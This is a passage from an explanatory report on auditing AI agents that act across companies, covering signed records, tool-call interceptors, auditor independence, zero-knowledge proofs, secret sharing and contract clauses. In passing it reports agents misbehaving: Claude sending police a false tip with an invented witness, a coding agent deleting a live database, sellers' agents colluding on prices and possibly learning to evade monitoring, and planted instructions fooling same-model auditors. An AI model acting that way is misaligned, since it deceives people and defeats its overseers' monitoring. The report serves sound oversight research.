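A signature would at least stop the agency from disowning its order. But as Reid and colleagues point out, a participant's signature on a record does not prove that an action happened, only that the participant committed itself to that account. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, separate six questions that people tend to merge:

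- Did the named company issue the record?
- Has the record changed since?
- Does it follow the agreed format?
- Does the recipient's own policy accept it?
- Is it enough evidence for the decision at hand?
- What legal effect does it have?

A valid signature answers the first two questions. The airline can be certain that the agency sent the order and still not know whether the traveller wanted business class. Li and Xia propose a design for exchanging such evidence, but have not built or tested it.

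Investigators will often have to work with some records missing. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, uses verdicts much like Zhao's and proves that a missing log can turn a firm verdict into "unknown" but can never turn "violated" into "complied" or the reverse. This is because a violation counts as established only if it occurs in every possible history that fits the records, and removing a record can only add possible histories. An investigator who has established a breach from two companies' records can therefore act on it without waiting for a third company's. The result holds only if nobody treats a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

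Han also found that good outcomes can hide broken rules. In 72 tests, one step in a team of agents broke the rule about which reports to count, for example by treating two copies of a news story as independent. The team still gave the right answer in 43 of them. Similarly, a traveller whose agency dropped the word "economy" but happened to book an economy seat would have no reason to complain, so complaints will understate how often agencies drop restrictions.

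Zhao leaves privacy and chains of delegating agents to later work. The flight booking involves both, since it passes through three agents and the records that would establish what happened contain other companies' business information.

### The cost of records, and what survives without them

*Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper by Zhao's group, presents three sets of measurements on whether agents can be audited in practice.

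A scan of the code of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. The paper reporting the scan argues that logs from such systems are unlikely to be trustworthy, because an attacker who can steer a tool can also affect what it records. That is plausible, but the scan did not count false or missing logs.

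A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. This added 8.3 milliseconds to the typical call, while a language model takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak reason not to keep tamper-evident records. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. However, it records which agent made a call but not the full chain of delegation behind it, so it would not record the link between the user's permission and the agency's order.

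The last experiment tested whether an auditor could identify the responsible agent after the logs were gone. Each agent's choice of words carried a faint statistical pattern tied to a secret key. With the keys, an auditor could attribute 82–87% of the final text to the right agent in teams of four to six. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, attribution fell to 22–24%, against 0–4% for other methods. Evidence that weak should not decide a dispute. The method also identifies only who wrote a passage, so it is little use when the dispute is about another kind of act, such as a ticket purchase. For it to work between companies, every firm would have to plant the patterns in advance and entrust its keys to someone.

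The paper's own research group developed all three tools but has not combined them in a complete audit. The paper lists as an unsolved problem how several parties, each with part of a trace, could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the whole trace.

### Three organisations, one of them dishonest

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) avoided that problem by giving every party a full copy of the record, then tested what happens when one party cheats.

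Ten agents, all using the same Grok model, lived in a simulated town and belonged to three organisations. The rules banned theft, assault, intimidation and arson, and agents could report offences. In half of the runs, one organisation hosted the town, checked every action, kept the only log and judged every complaint. The other half had no host. Agents signed each action, and it took effect only if both other organisations accepted it. Complaints went to organisations other than the accused agent's.

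The researchers tested each arrangement both with all three organisations honest and with one of them cheating. The cheating organisation favoured its own agents, falsified its records and made false accusations against the others. They ran each combination five times, for 20 runs in all, and each run lasted two simulated days.

| Arrangement | Crimes committed | Crimes refused | False accusations upheld |
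|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None made |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | None made |
| Shared record, one cheat | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host did as well as the shared record. With a dishonest host, the cheat's agents committed 71 crimes and the host upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. The result illustrates the danger in the marketplace that Tomašev and colleagues propose, where the monitor's operator also controls the evidence against itself.

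These outcomes followed almost automatically from the rules, and the researchers treated them as checks that the simulation worked. Their two real predictions were about how the agents would react, and both were wrong. They expected victims to stop complaining to a host that ignored them, but complaints from the honest organisations' agents rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second. They also expected retaliation to increase, but it did not. No agent proposed expelling a member of the dishonest organisation. A company should not expect its agents to notice that a platform is cheating them.

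The experiment is narrow. It used one model and few runs. One agent committed all 71 crimes, and its profile included an instruction to create conflict. The researchers scripted the cheating, and no agent could attack the record-keeping software. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol they were testing, and all three designed its system of rules. However, they registered their plans in advance and published the code and data.

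Two features would cause trouble in a real booking. Every organisation holds a copy of every entry, so an airline could read what its rivals offered the agency. The scheme also relies on a neutral third organisation to decide between accuser and accused, and there is none when only two companies are involved. The software can enforce a rule such as "no order may be wider than the permission", but Hyland-Wood and colleagues accept that it can't tell whether a permitted message is misleading.

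### Who checks the checker

Somebody still has to read the records, and increasingly that will be another AI agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose scoring an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

- **Principal:** who controls and pays the auditor. Self-review scores 0, an outside firm that the audited company pays scores 2, and an auditor that a third party such as a regulator appoints and pays scores 3.
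- **Substrate:** which technical components the auditor shares with the audited agent, above all the language model. The same model with the same tools scores 0.
- **Evidence:** who could have altered the records unnoticed. An agent's own account scores 0, and ordinary logs that the provider controls score 1.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a failure on any one can spoil the audit. A regulator's audit gets 0 if it uses the company's own model to review the agent's own account of events. Anthropic's search of its transcripts, in which Claude reviewed Claude's conduct, would also get 0, since the company was reviewing itself. Such a search can still find incidents, as Anthropic's did, but it gives outsiders little assurance about what it missed.

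The substrate score is the least familiar, and Ghanem and Al-Bander support it with a model from reliability engineering. It uses these symbols:

- *p* is the probability that one reviewer misses a given fault.
- *γ* is the probability that something the reviewers share makes all of them miss it together.
- *q* is the probability that a reviewer misses it independently, when no shared failure occurs.
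- *k* is the number of reviewers.
- *β* is *γ*/*p*, the share of a reviewer's misses that are shared.

Suppose there is a probability *γ* that every reviewer misses a fault for a shared reason, and that otherwise each reviewer misses it independently with probability *q*. One reviewer then misses the fault with probability *p* = *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*, and all *k* reviewers miss it with probability *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*ᵏ. Adding reviewers brings *q*ᵏ closer to zero but doesn't change *γ*.

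If there are 1,000 faults and each reviewer misses 100 of them, *p* is 0.10. For reviewers from one model family, Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that *β* is 0.90, which makes *γ* 0.09, so every reviewer misses the same 90 faults. Each reviewer also misses about 10 of the remaining 910, usually different ones, so *q* is about 0.011. A second reviewer catches nearly all of the first one's 10 but none of the 90, leaving almost nothing that a third could catch.

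| Reviewers | Faults missed: same model family (*β* = 0.90) | Different vendors (*β* = 0.46) | Fully independent (*β* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 49 | 10 |
| 3 | 90 | 46 | 1 |
| 10 | 90 | 46 | 0 |

The 0.90 is an assumption. The 0.46 derives from a measurement in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between the models' errors, *ρ*, was 0.391. A panel of *n* correlated judges is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which here is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. The same formula limited the nine firms' pooled counts earlier. At this correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges.

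The panel barely beat its best member on one set of questions (72.0% against 71.8%) and did worse than its best member on two others. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5% of items in the first set. But judging sentences is different from auditing agents, and several of the models were already old, so the 0.46 is only a rough guide.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that data on pairs of reviewers can't show whether there are some faults that every reviewer will miss or only faults that are harder to find. If faults only vary in difficulty, the same data would imply that nine reviewers from different vendors miss about 9 faults in 1,000 instead of 46. Tests with three or more reviewers could distinguish the two possibilities, but nobody has yet run them on audits of agents. Some shared blind spots still seem very likely, because a planted instruction that fools one copy of a model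 will probably fool the copy that audits it.

In the model, an outside firm that uses the audited company's AI model finds and reports 9% of what the agent missed, for the kind of fault the firm handles worst. An in-house team with a different AI model and better-protected records finds and reports 52% for its own worst kind. These percentages depend on assumed inputs and don't predict how a real audit would perform, but they suggest asking an auditor which AI model it uses as well as who pays it.

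When a process spans several companies, an AI auditor may share a model with one of the agents it checks. If the three agents in the flight example run on GPT, Claude and Gemini, this is true of an auditor from any of those families. A human or simple software can repeat the important checks instead. A program can compare "one economy ticket" with "one ticket, any class" without using a language model, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the agents' models. But it would miss anything its author didn't think to check, such as an agency that always picks the economy fare with the highest commission.

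## Checking conduct without seeing everything

An auditor who reads the booking agency's trace to find out why its agent ordered "any class" may also learn what commission each airline pays, how the agency ranks fares and the passport numbers of its customers. The trace might contain passwords or show which attacks get past the agency's filters. A dishonest inspector could sell this information or pass it to a rival, and a careless one could let it be stolen. Gopalakrishna (2026) warns in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* that a log store can become a "shadow database", because it holds a second copy of every sensitive value.

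A company may have good reasons to refuse an inspection even if its agents behaved perfectly. Several methods let an inspector check conduct while seeing less of it, but most work only if the question is defined precisely in advance.

### Access in stages

The simplest method needs no cryptography. The inspector starts with very little and receives more only when a finding justifies it. For the booking agency, the stages might be:

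1. monthly counts of orders, refunds and complaints for each airline
2. if the counts look odd, a list of the agent's actions in the affected bookings, with codes in place of names and prices
3. if an action seems to break a rule, the messages immediately before and after it
4. if those messages don't explain it, the full trace

Reid and colleagues describe a technique that would suit the second stage. An agent works only with placeholders, such as a code for the customer's name, while separate software holds the real values and fills in only those the recipient is allowed to see. They suggest it as a way to stop agents leaking data to each other, but it could also limit what an inspector sees.

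*Write Once, Check Many* (2026) tests a related way of dividing the work between two language models. One writes a chronological ledger of everything an agent did. The other later receives the ledger and a policy, and decides whether the agent broke the policy. It can also give a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and an inspector could request the messages themselves if the score is high enough. The researchers wrote their policies after the ledgers existed, so the method can handle rules that nobody had thought of when the agent acted. But a ledger can still expose private details, such as names and prices, because it describes every action in detail.

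Staged access mostly takes time and argument, because someone has to decide at each stage whether the evidence justifies the next. Its main weakness is that the first stage can miss misconduct. A seller's agent that invents a rival offer still makes a normal number of normal-looking sales, so the inspector would never reach the message containing the lie.

### Selective disclosure from signed records

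The agency could also reveal one fact from a record and prove that the fact has not changed. An auditor needs the whole record to check an ordinary signature. For selective disclosure, the agency's software attaches a long random number, called a *salt*, to each fact, computes a hash of the two together, and signs the list of hashes instead of the facts.

In a dispute, the agency hands over "scope: any class" with its salt. The auditor computes the hash, finds it in the signed list and knows that the agency committed to that fact when it signed. The commission stays hidden behind its own hash. There are only a few fare classes, so without the salt anyone could hash "economy", "business" and "first" and see which result was in the list.

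Revealing only some of the facts in a signed record takes negligible computing power. The auditor still learns who signed the record and how many facts it contains, although the software can add decoy hashes to disguise the number. The larger problem is that the agency chooses what to reveal. An auditor should therefore name the required facts beforehand and treat a refusal to reveal them like a missing record.

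*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies the idea to whole events in an agent's log. Its design encrypts the content of every event by default, and the operator can reveal one event to an outsider without revealing the rest. The target is less than a millisecond of added time per event, and completeness is explicitly not a goal.

### Zero-knowledge proofs that a rule was kept

Selective disclosure reveals the chosen fact in full, whereas a *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about a fact is true without revealing the fact itself. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that proves it has enough funds without disclosing the account balance.

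Gopalakrishna built a working system and applied it to share trading. One agent prepares a client's order, and a second must check that the order is within the client's limit but has no need to know the amount. With an invented order of €8,000 and a limit of €10,000, the proof works like this:

1. A *gateway*, a small program with no language model in it, issues a fresh random number for this order. The proof will cover that number and the order's identifier, so nobody can reuse it for another order.
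2. The ordering side publishes a *commitment* to the amount, *C* = *vG* + *rH*. Here *v* is the amount, *r* is a secret random number, and *G* and *H* are fixed public elements of a mathematical group. *C* reveals nothing about *v*, and in practice the sender cannot later claim that it stood for a different amount.
3. Anyone can subtract *C* from 10,000*G*. The result is a commitment to the difference between limit and order, which is €2,000, but it doesn't reveal that number.
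4. The ordering side proves that the hidden difference lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. An order of €12,000 would make the difference −2,000, which this kind of arithmetic turns into an enormous positive number far outside the range. The ordering side could not produce a valid proof.
5. The gateway checks the proof and logs the commitment and the result, without the amount.

The second agent learns that the order is within the limit, and which agent made it. Proofs against a series of different limits would reveal the amount, so it matters who sets the limits. In Gopalakrishna's design, a governance team signs every rule so that a compromised agent can't register a very high limit and truthfully prove that it complied. If the agents belonged to two companies, the companies would have to agree on who signs.

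The proof was 608 bytes long. It took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check on one ordinary virtual processor, so speed is again no obstacle. An agency could also give an auditor one proof covering many orders. A combined proof of 16 larger statements took about 173 milliseconds to create. It was 928 bytes long, compared with 10,752 bytes for separate proofs, and took about half as long to check.

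The system passed eleven adversarial experiments, which included forged proofs, reused proofs and tampering. The results are good evidence that an agent cannot fake a proof, but they don't measure how much misbehaviour a company would catch with the system. Gopalakrishna mainly considers a single enterprise whose departments keep data from each other. The proofs would be the same between companies, but the study doesn't cover the identity checks and legal arrangements that companies would need.

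Other designs are less well supported. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes proofs about messages that agents send over the Model Context Protocol, so that an auditor can verify the exchange without reading it. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), which is not the Aegis program that intercepts tool calls, gives a useful account of how to turn a written policy into something provable. Its example is an agent that may record data only up to a certain level of secrecy. The agent's clearance and the data's classification each become a number from 1 to 4, and the rule becomes "clearance minus classification is at least 0". The agency could treat "one economy ticket" in much the same way, but nobody knows how to express "do not mislead the supplier" as arithmetic.

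A valid proof can also rest on a false number. An agent could commit to €8,000, prove that this is within the limit and then place an order for €12,000. Gopalakrishna regards this gap, rather than the work of generating proofs, as the main limitation of the approach. Two remedies could help, provided the database that holds the real amount is correct. One is to create the proof right beside the database and have the database sign the commitment. The other is to have protected hardware attest to the program that read the amount, though Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock attestation service.

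*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence that an action was authorised from evidence of what the agent did. Even if an auditor accepts the agency's proof that it was allowed to order an economy ticket, the auditor still needs the airline's record to find out what the agency ordered.

### A joint total from three private counts

Proofs concern one company's data, but some patterns are too faint to notice unless several companies pool their totals. Suppose three firms have counted 8, 6 and 9 suspicious requests from outside agents this week. They want to know whether the total exceeds 20, but none wants to reveal its own count, which might suggest weak security.

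With *additive secret sharing*, each firm splits its count into three random-looking numbers, called shares, and gives one to each participant. The firms keep only the last two digits of any sum, which still gives the correct total as long as that total is below 100. Firm A splits its 8 into 41, 73 and 94, which add up to 208, and the last two digits are 08.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
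|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's count, 8 | 41 | 73 | 94 |
| Firm B's count, 6 | 17 | 52 | 37 |
| Firm C's count, 9 | 88 | 5 | 16 |
| Sum of the shares received | 46 | 30 | 47 |

Each firm adds up the shares in its own column and publishes only that sum. The three published numbers add up to 123, so the total is 23. Firm B has seen the share of 73 from Firm A, but A chose its shares at random, so 73 was equally likely whatever A's count was.

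This basic version reveals more than the firms asked for, because everyone learns that the total is 23. Firm A can subtract its own 8 to find that the other two had 15 between them. If A and B share their figures, they can work out that C had 9.

To learn only yes or no, the firms must not publish their column sums directly. They first create a random mask between 0 and 99 that none of them knows. Each firm holds only a share of the mask and a share of each of its binary digits. Say the mask is 58. Each firm adds its share of the mask to its column sum before publishing, so the published numbers now add up to 23 + 58 = 81. Since the mask is unknown, 81 is consistent with any total. But the total can be 20 or less only if the mask is between 61 and 81. The firms use their shares of the binary digits to test whether it is, which takes several more rounds of messages and reveals only the result.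 The mask is outside that range, so the total is above 20 and the answer is yes.

Even if the answer is yes, Firm A learns that the others have at least 13 between them. Seven answers to the same question with different thresholds would be enough to find any total below 100, so the firms should agree in advance how often anyone may ask.

For the basic sum, the firms only have to exchange six shares and publish one number each. The comparison needs more messages and more complicated software, and all the firms have to take part at the same time. Neither version prevents a firm from lying about its count. If Firm C enters 0 instead of 9, the total is 14 and the answer to the comparison is no. Stricter versions can detect a firm that departs from the procedure, but not one that follows it with a false count.

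### Noise in published totals

An exact total can expose an individual even if nobody sees the separate counts. If the published total is 23 requests, someone who knows about 22 of them can tell that there was one more. The publisher can prevent this by adding a random number to the total.

*Differential privacy* is the standard way to decide how much noise to add. It requires that including or excluding any one request changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. For a simple count, the publisher can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the factor is about 1.65 and the scale is 2. A true total of 23 would then come out at 20 or less about 11% of the time and fail to raise the alarm.

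That much noise hides a single request. To hide a whole firm's contribution, which can range from 0 to 10, the noise scale has to be ten times as large. The total of 23 would then be published as 20 or less 43% of the time, which makes the alarm scarcely better than a coin toss. With a total of 10,000, the same noise would hardly matter, because the published figure would be within 60 of the true one 95% of the time. Adding noise therefore suits statistics about thousands of agents but is nearly useless for a total from three firms.

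Publishers also can't release fresh versions of the same figure indefinitely, because readers could average them and cancel out the noise.

### Protected hardware

None of these methods can assess the meaning of a message. In principle, a company could run a language model over its messages and give a zero-knowledge proof that the model ran correctly. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters.

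A *trusted execution environment* offers a more practical route. This is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Two companies that wanted to compare their agents' traces could use one as follows:

1. They agree on an auditing program and load it into the sealed area.
2. The processor attests which program it has loaded, and both companies check that it is the version they agreed on.
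3. Each company encrypts its trace so that only the program in the sealed area can read it.
4. The program compares the traces, releases its verdict and erases the rest.

Neither company sees the other's trace, but both have to trust the processor's manufacturer. Researchers have extracted secrets from several commercial processors of this kind, so they offer weaker protection than a mathematical proof.

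*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor in the sealed area, where it can answer questions such as whether a program contains hard-coded passwords. In tests that included deliberately wrong programs, the auditor distinguished programs that met the requirements from those that did not. These tests were on software code, which is more regular than a negotiation. The most private setup runs a small open-weight model entirely inside the sealed area, but a small model reasons less deeply, and the quality of the audit depends heavily on the model.

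Each verdict reveals some information. *Agentic Witnessing* limits how many questions an inspector may ask, which caps the leak at about 80 bits per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers and far too little to copy a trace. But 20 such answers are enough to find a company's price limit to the nearest euro, anywhere up to €1 million, if each question halves the remaining range. Someone therefore has to approve the questions as well as count them.

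The grant evaluation paper also warns of prompt injection. An AI auditor would be exposed to it too, because agents' traces are full of text that counterparties wrote.

### What agent payments disclose

Selective disclosure for AI agents is closest to everyday use in card payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), now at version 0.2, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft at version 0.1, specify who receives which part of the user's instructions. Both go further than Mastercard's existing service in Australia.

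Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user's authorisation has two signed parts: the *Checkout Mandate*, which covers what the agent may buy, and the *Payment Mandate*, which covers what it may pay. If the user is present, they approve the final versions of both. Otherwise they sign a set of limits, and the agent later signs final versions within them. Mastercard's draft makes a similar split.

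| Recipient | AP2 | Verifiable Intent, when the agent buys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Items, price and terms; those of the user's shopping limits that apply to this order; a payment token | The final checkout and its hash |
| Card network | If it takes part in the approval: payee, amount, payment method, a hash of the checkout and the relevant payment limits | The final payment values, the payment method and the same hash |
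| Card issuer | The payment request, perhaps with a signal that an agent was involved; the Payment Mandate, if another party shares it | No separate part in the draft's overview |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is vaguest about the issuer, stating only that the Payment Mandate "may be shared" with the network and issuer. An issuing bank deciding whether a customer authorised a purchase therefore cannot count on receiving the evidence. The Payment Mandate also has an optional field for "risk signals" with no fixed content, which could reveal much more to the recipients than the amount and the payee.

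The split also protects shoppers in small ways. If a user allows an agent to buy from either of two shoe shops, the chosen shop sees its own name on the list but not its competitor's. The network sees a hash of the basket instead of its contents. A network that guessed the exact contents might confirm the guess by hashing it, so AP2 relies on randomness in the merchant's signature to prevent this. The documentation of UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, notes that version 0.2 states this requirement in two inconsistent ways.

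In a dispute, an investigator who holds both mandates recomputes the hash from the checkout and compares it with the one in the Payment Mandate. A match proves that the payment was for that basket. However, AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep the mandates or how an investigator would obtain them, and Mastercard's draft excludes dispute resolution. Mastercard promises that the parties can verify transaction details in a dispute without exposing sensitive information beyond that process. But a recipient could still pass the information on, because the cryptography can only limit what each party receives.

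Neither specification would reliably have prevented the business-class ticket. A price cap would have blocked an expensive one. To block a cheap one under AP2, the user would have had to list the acceptable fares by item number, or AP2's developers would have had to define a new kind of limit for fare classes. In Mastercard's draft, software enforces the amount, payee and merchant, but product descriptions are only informative, so the software would probably not have enforced "economy". AP2 also postpones rules for delegation from one shopping agent to another, and the flight booking passed through three agents.

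Some limits can be checked only if somebody keeps a running total of purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may stay within the limit and the fourth may exceed it, even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, has drafted a shared service where authorised companies could register and look up users' instructions. The service would catch the fourth purchase, but it would also gather in one place the kind of information that the split mandates keep apart.

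### When someone has to read the messages

Selective disclosure, proofs and joint totals all depend on someone having written down the right question. In the case of the false murder tip, software could have checked most of the rules in Claude's instructions, such as the ban on logging in, and as far as is known Claude broke none of those. A cryptographic proof of compliance with them would have been valid, even though the police received a tip involving an invented witness. Only the ban on "destructive" messages might have covered the tip, and applying that rule requires someone to read the message and understand how a false lead could harm a murder investigation.

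Bargaining raises the same difficulty. If a seller's agent claims that another customer has offered €12 a unit, the seller could prove that it holds a signed offer of at least €12 without naming the customer. If the agent only hints that "others are paying a lot more", there is no definite statement to prove, though the hint may mislead the buyer just as much.

An AI auditor in protected hardware might detect either problem if someone asks it a broad enough question. But broad questions are the hardest to answer reliably, and they give an inspector the most opportunity to probe for secrets.

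Random sampling can find misbehaviour that nobody anticipated, but it exposes some innocent content. The company first gives the inspector a hash of every session, so that it can't alter a session without being detected once it knows which ones the inspector will read. The inspector then reads a random sample of sessions in full. If an agent misbehaves in 3% of its sessions, a sample of 100 will include at least one of them 95% of the time. If it misbehaves in one session in a thousand, the chance falls to about 10%. The inspector also has to recognise the misbehaviour, which in a shared process may require the matching session from the other company.

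## Access granted by contracts and shared rules

The traveller's refund depends on two records that the agency and the airline have no duty to show anyone. A contract can create that duty, but the companies have to agree on it before their agents start dealing with each other. Once a customer has complained, the company whose record looks bad has a reason to refuse to show it, and may already have deleted it.

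### What an agreement has to settle

A clause that gives each side only "the right to audit" leaves most practical questions unanswered. The table lists these questions, with invented answers that the agency and the airline might adopt.

| Question | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Which records? | Every order as sent and as received, with the job identifier, the fare class and the permission behind it |
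| Kept for how long? | Until twelve months after the date of travel |
| Who may ask? | Either company, or an assessor whom both have approved; travellers ask through the company that sold the ticket |
| On what trigger? | A customer's complaint, or a mismatch between the two companies' records |
| How fast? | The holder stops deletion within one day and delivers the records within five working days |
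| Who pays? | The holder, for up to 20 bookings a year; after that the requester, unless the records show a breach |
| What may the reader do with them? | Resolve the complaint, and nothing else; delete the copies after 90 days |
| Who settles disputes? | A named arbitrator, who may assume the worst if a record is missing without good reason |

Rules on what triggers access to another company's records, and who pays for it, involve compromises. If an airline had to prove a breach before it could see a travel agency's record, it would usually need that record to prove the breach. With no trigger at all, the airline could browse the agency's orders to find out which of its rivals the agency prefers. Small companies will rarely ask for access if the requester always pays, while a competitor can overload the holder with requests if the holder always pays.

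Published standards are most specific about which records to keep. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, requires logs of AI systems to include the exact output and the model version. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, lists inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata as records to keep, according to the copy at myctrl.tools.

The standards are much vaguer about how long companies must keep their logs. HITRUST's auditors check that a company's logs are "retained, protected, and sanitized" as its own policy requires, and AIUC-1 calls for "appropriate retention periods". Two companies could meet the same standard while one keeps its logs for a month and the other for a year, so their logs of the same event could be compared for only a month.

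Some standards cover more than a single company. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists "Cross-organizational audit logging" as a security control separate from retention. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tells auditors to confirm that a customer's procurement documents state audit requirements for vendors, though the customer still has to write them. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires audit data to be searchable, exportable and linked by shared identifiers, so a company whose software meets it has little basis for claiming that it cannot extract the data for one booking.

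### Controls that belong in the agreement

Companies can promise each other more than access to records after a complaint. Reid and colleagues put several other controls in the agreement, mainly because a company would have little reason to adopt them on its own.

Reid and colleagues would oblige participants to monitor their own agents and share the results with whoever runs the common framework. Their example is a marketplace where sellers' agents learn to match each other's price rises. A seller whose monitoring reveals this reasoning must tell the marketplace and withdraw its agent. If no seller notices, the marketplace's own price monitoring should detect the pattern and suspend the agents. The second safeguard is probably the stronger one, since the first requires a seller to report something that makes it money. Reid and colleagues also warn against training agents to avoid triggering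 the monitoring, because the agents may learn to collude in ways it can't detect.

The agreement should also require participants to report incidents to each other. A harmful instruction may pass through four companies and do visible damage in only one, and unless that company reports it, the other three have to discover the problem themselves. Voluntary reporting has produced little information so far. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record harms that have already become public, such as a coding agent's deletion of a live database, while companies keep less visible failures to themselves for fear of embarrassment.

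An agreement to report incidents has to define what counts as one, and should preferably include near misses. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC (the company behind AIUC-1) noted that the board's report on AI already covers sharing information about both. Companies will report more readily if the agreement also limits who can read the reports and protects personal data and legal advice.

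Joint testing addresses failures that no participant can reproduce alone. Each company would have to enter its agents in a shared test environment, where all participants could see the results. Without a shared environment, a company can build imitation counterparties, perhaps from copies of its own agent. This is cheaper, but Reid and colleagues consider it less valid because it depends on guesses about how the other companies built their agents. If a travel agency tests its agent against an imitation airline agent that runs on the same model, both may also misread the same words in the same way, so the test would miss the misunderstandings that arise between real companies.

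Dispute rules matter because both companies may believe their agents behaved correctly. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The seller may already have shipped the goods.

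Complete logs would show what happened, but to settle who should bear the loss, the agreement also has to state whether the withdrawal of a permission binds the seller before the seller hears of it. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared vocabulary for terms such as "authorise payment", named arbitrators, rules of evidence and a period in which either side can cancel an expensive deal. They also suggest that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before they commit. Rechecking the limit during that confirmation would have prevented the dispute in the server example.

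### How much of a counterparty to inspect

Reid and colleagues would accept that part of the system remains opaque, and do not think companies should demand "fully inspectable" counterparties. They would add monitoring across all participants to catch harm that no single company can see.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends that a company using another firm's agents require the supplier to disclose what the agents can do and how they handle data. The company should also request technical features such as a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls and access history. If the supplier can't provide them, the company should consider another supplier, build its own agent or narrow the task, for example by keeping sensitive data out of it.

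Stronger inspection rights are easiest to justify in individual disputes. Market-wide monitoring might show that an agency's customers complain unusually often, but not why a particular traveller received a business-class ticket. A buyer who suspects that a rival offer was invented needs evidence about that offer, which average prices don't provide. A company that has to answer for its own agent's decisions may also need to show what information it received from others.

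However, inspection rights are usually mutual. An agency that demands the airline's full traces will probably have to share its own, including its commissions and its customers' price limits. IMDA's advice also assumes that the company can switch suppliers. A small travel agency that depends on one airline can't insist on a logging clause the way a large retailer can, so it will accept whatever terms the airline offers.

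A limited right of access seems to suit most commercial dealings better than full inspection or none. It covers the records of a disputed transaction, and an outside reader reviews anything confidential. Market-wide monitoring can run alongside it. Access to full traces is easier to justify when the possible harm is severe or the limited records contradict each other.

### Who has to keep the trail together

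A right to request records is of little use if nobody has made sure the records can be combined. The table compares how three documents assign that work.

| Document | Who has the duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 Singapore Consensus | Whoever operates the orchestration layer | Keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations |
| IMDA | The company that deploys the agent | Its own accountability, supported by contracts with outside suppliers |
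| AIUC-1 | The company that seeks certification | Logs of its own system, and monitoring of outsiders' access to it |

The Singapore Consensus comes closest to assigning the duty needed in the flight example. IMDA instead focuses on the deployer, which remains accountable for its agents' decisions even if other companies supplied the model, platform and tools. It advises deployers to settle in their contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable if a gap remains.

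AIUC-1 is narrower still. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that it assesses specific deployments, and MCP Shield reports that an update in the second quarter of 2026 made monitoring of third-party access mandatory. This gives a certified company better evidence of what outsiders do in its systems, but doesn't let it see what happens in theirs. Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1 discusses a shared, trusted log only for several principals within one organisation, but they think such a log would also work between companies.

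None of the three documents automatically binds a company. Conventus Law describes IMDA's framework as voluntary, although companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A contract can make such a document binding by requiring both sides to follow it. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests insurance and procurement standards as incentives. An insurer or a large customer could, for example, refuse to deal with companies that keep no usable records.

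The flight example has no orchestrator, so no one in it has the duty set out in the Singapore Consensus. Under IMDA's approach, each of the three deployers is responsible for its own agent, but none of them is responsible for connecting their records.

The companies could fix this with a contract clause that each one passes on to the next. The deployer of the user's agent would require the agency to preserve the job identifier and to impose the same duty on any company it calls. The agency would then put that requirement in its contract with the airline. Large companies already pass obligations to subcontractors in this way. But the duty stops at the first interaction without a contract, such as an anonymous visit to a public website.

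Having more than one orchestrator causes a different problem. Suppose a company's travel software coordinates agents for flights, hotels and visas, and the flight agency's software coordinates several airlines. Both companies operate an orchestration layer, so each might keep a coherent trail under its own job number and assume that the other will match the two. It can also be unclear which company "operates" the orchestration software when one supplies it and another configures it.

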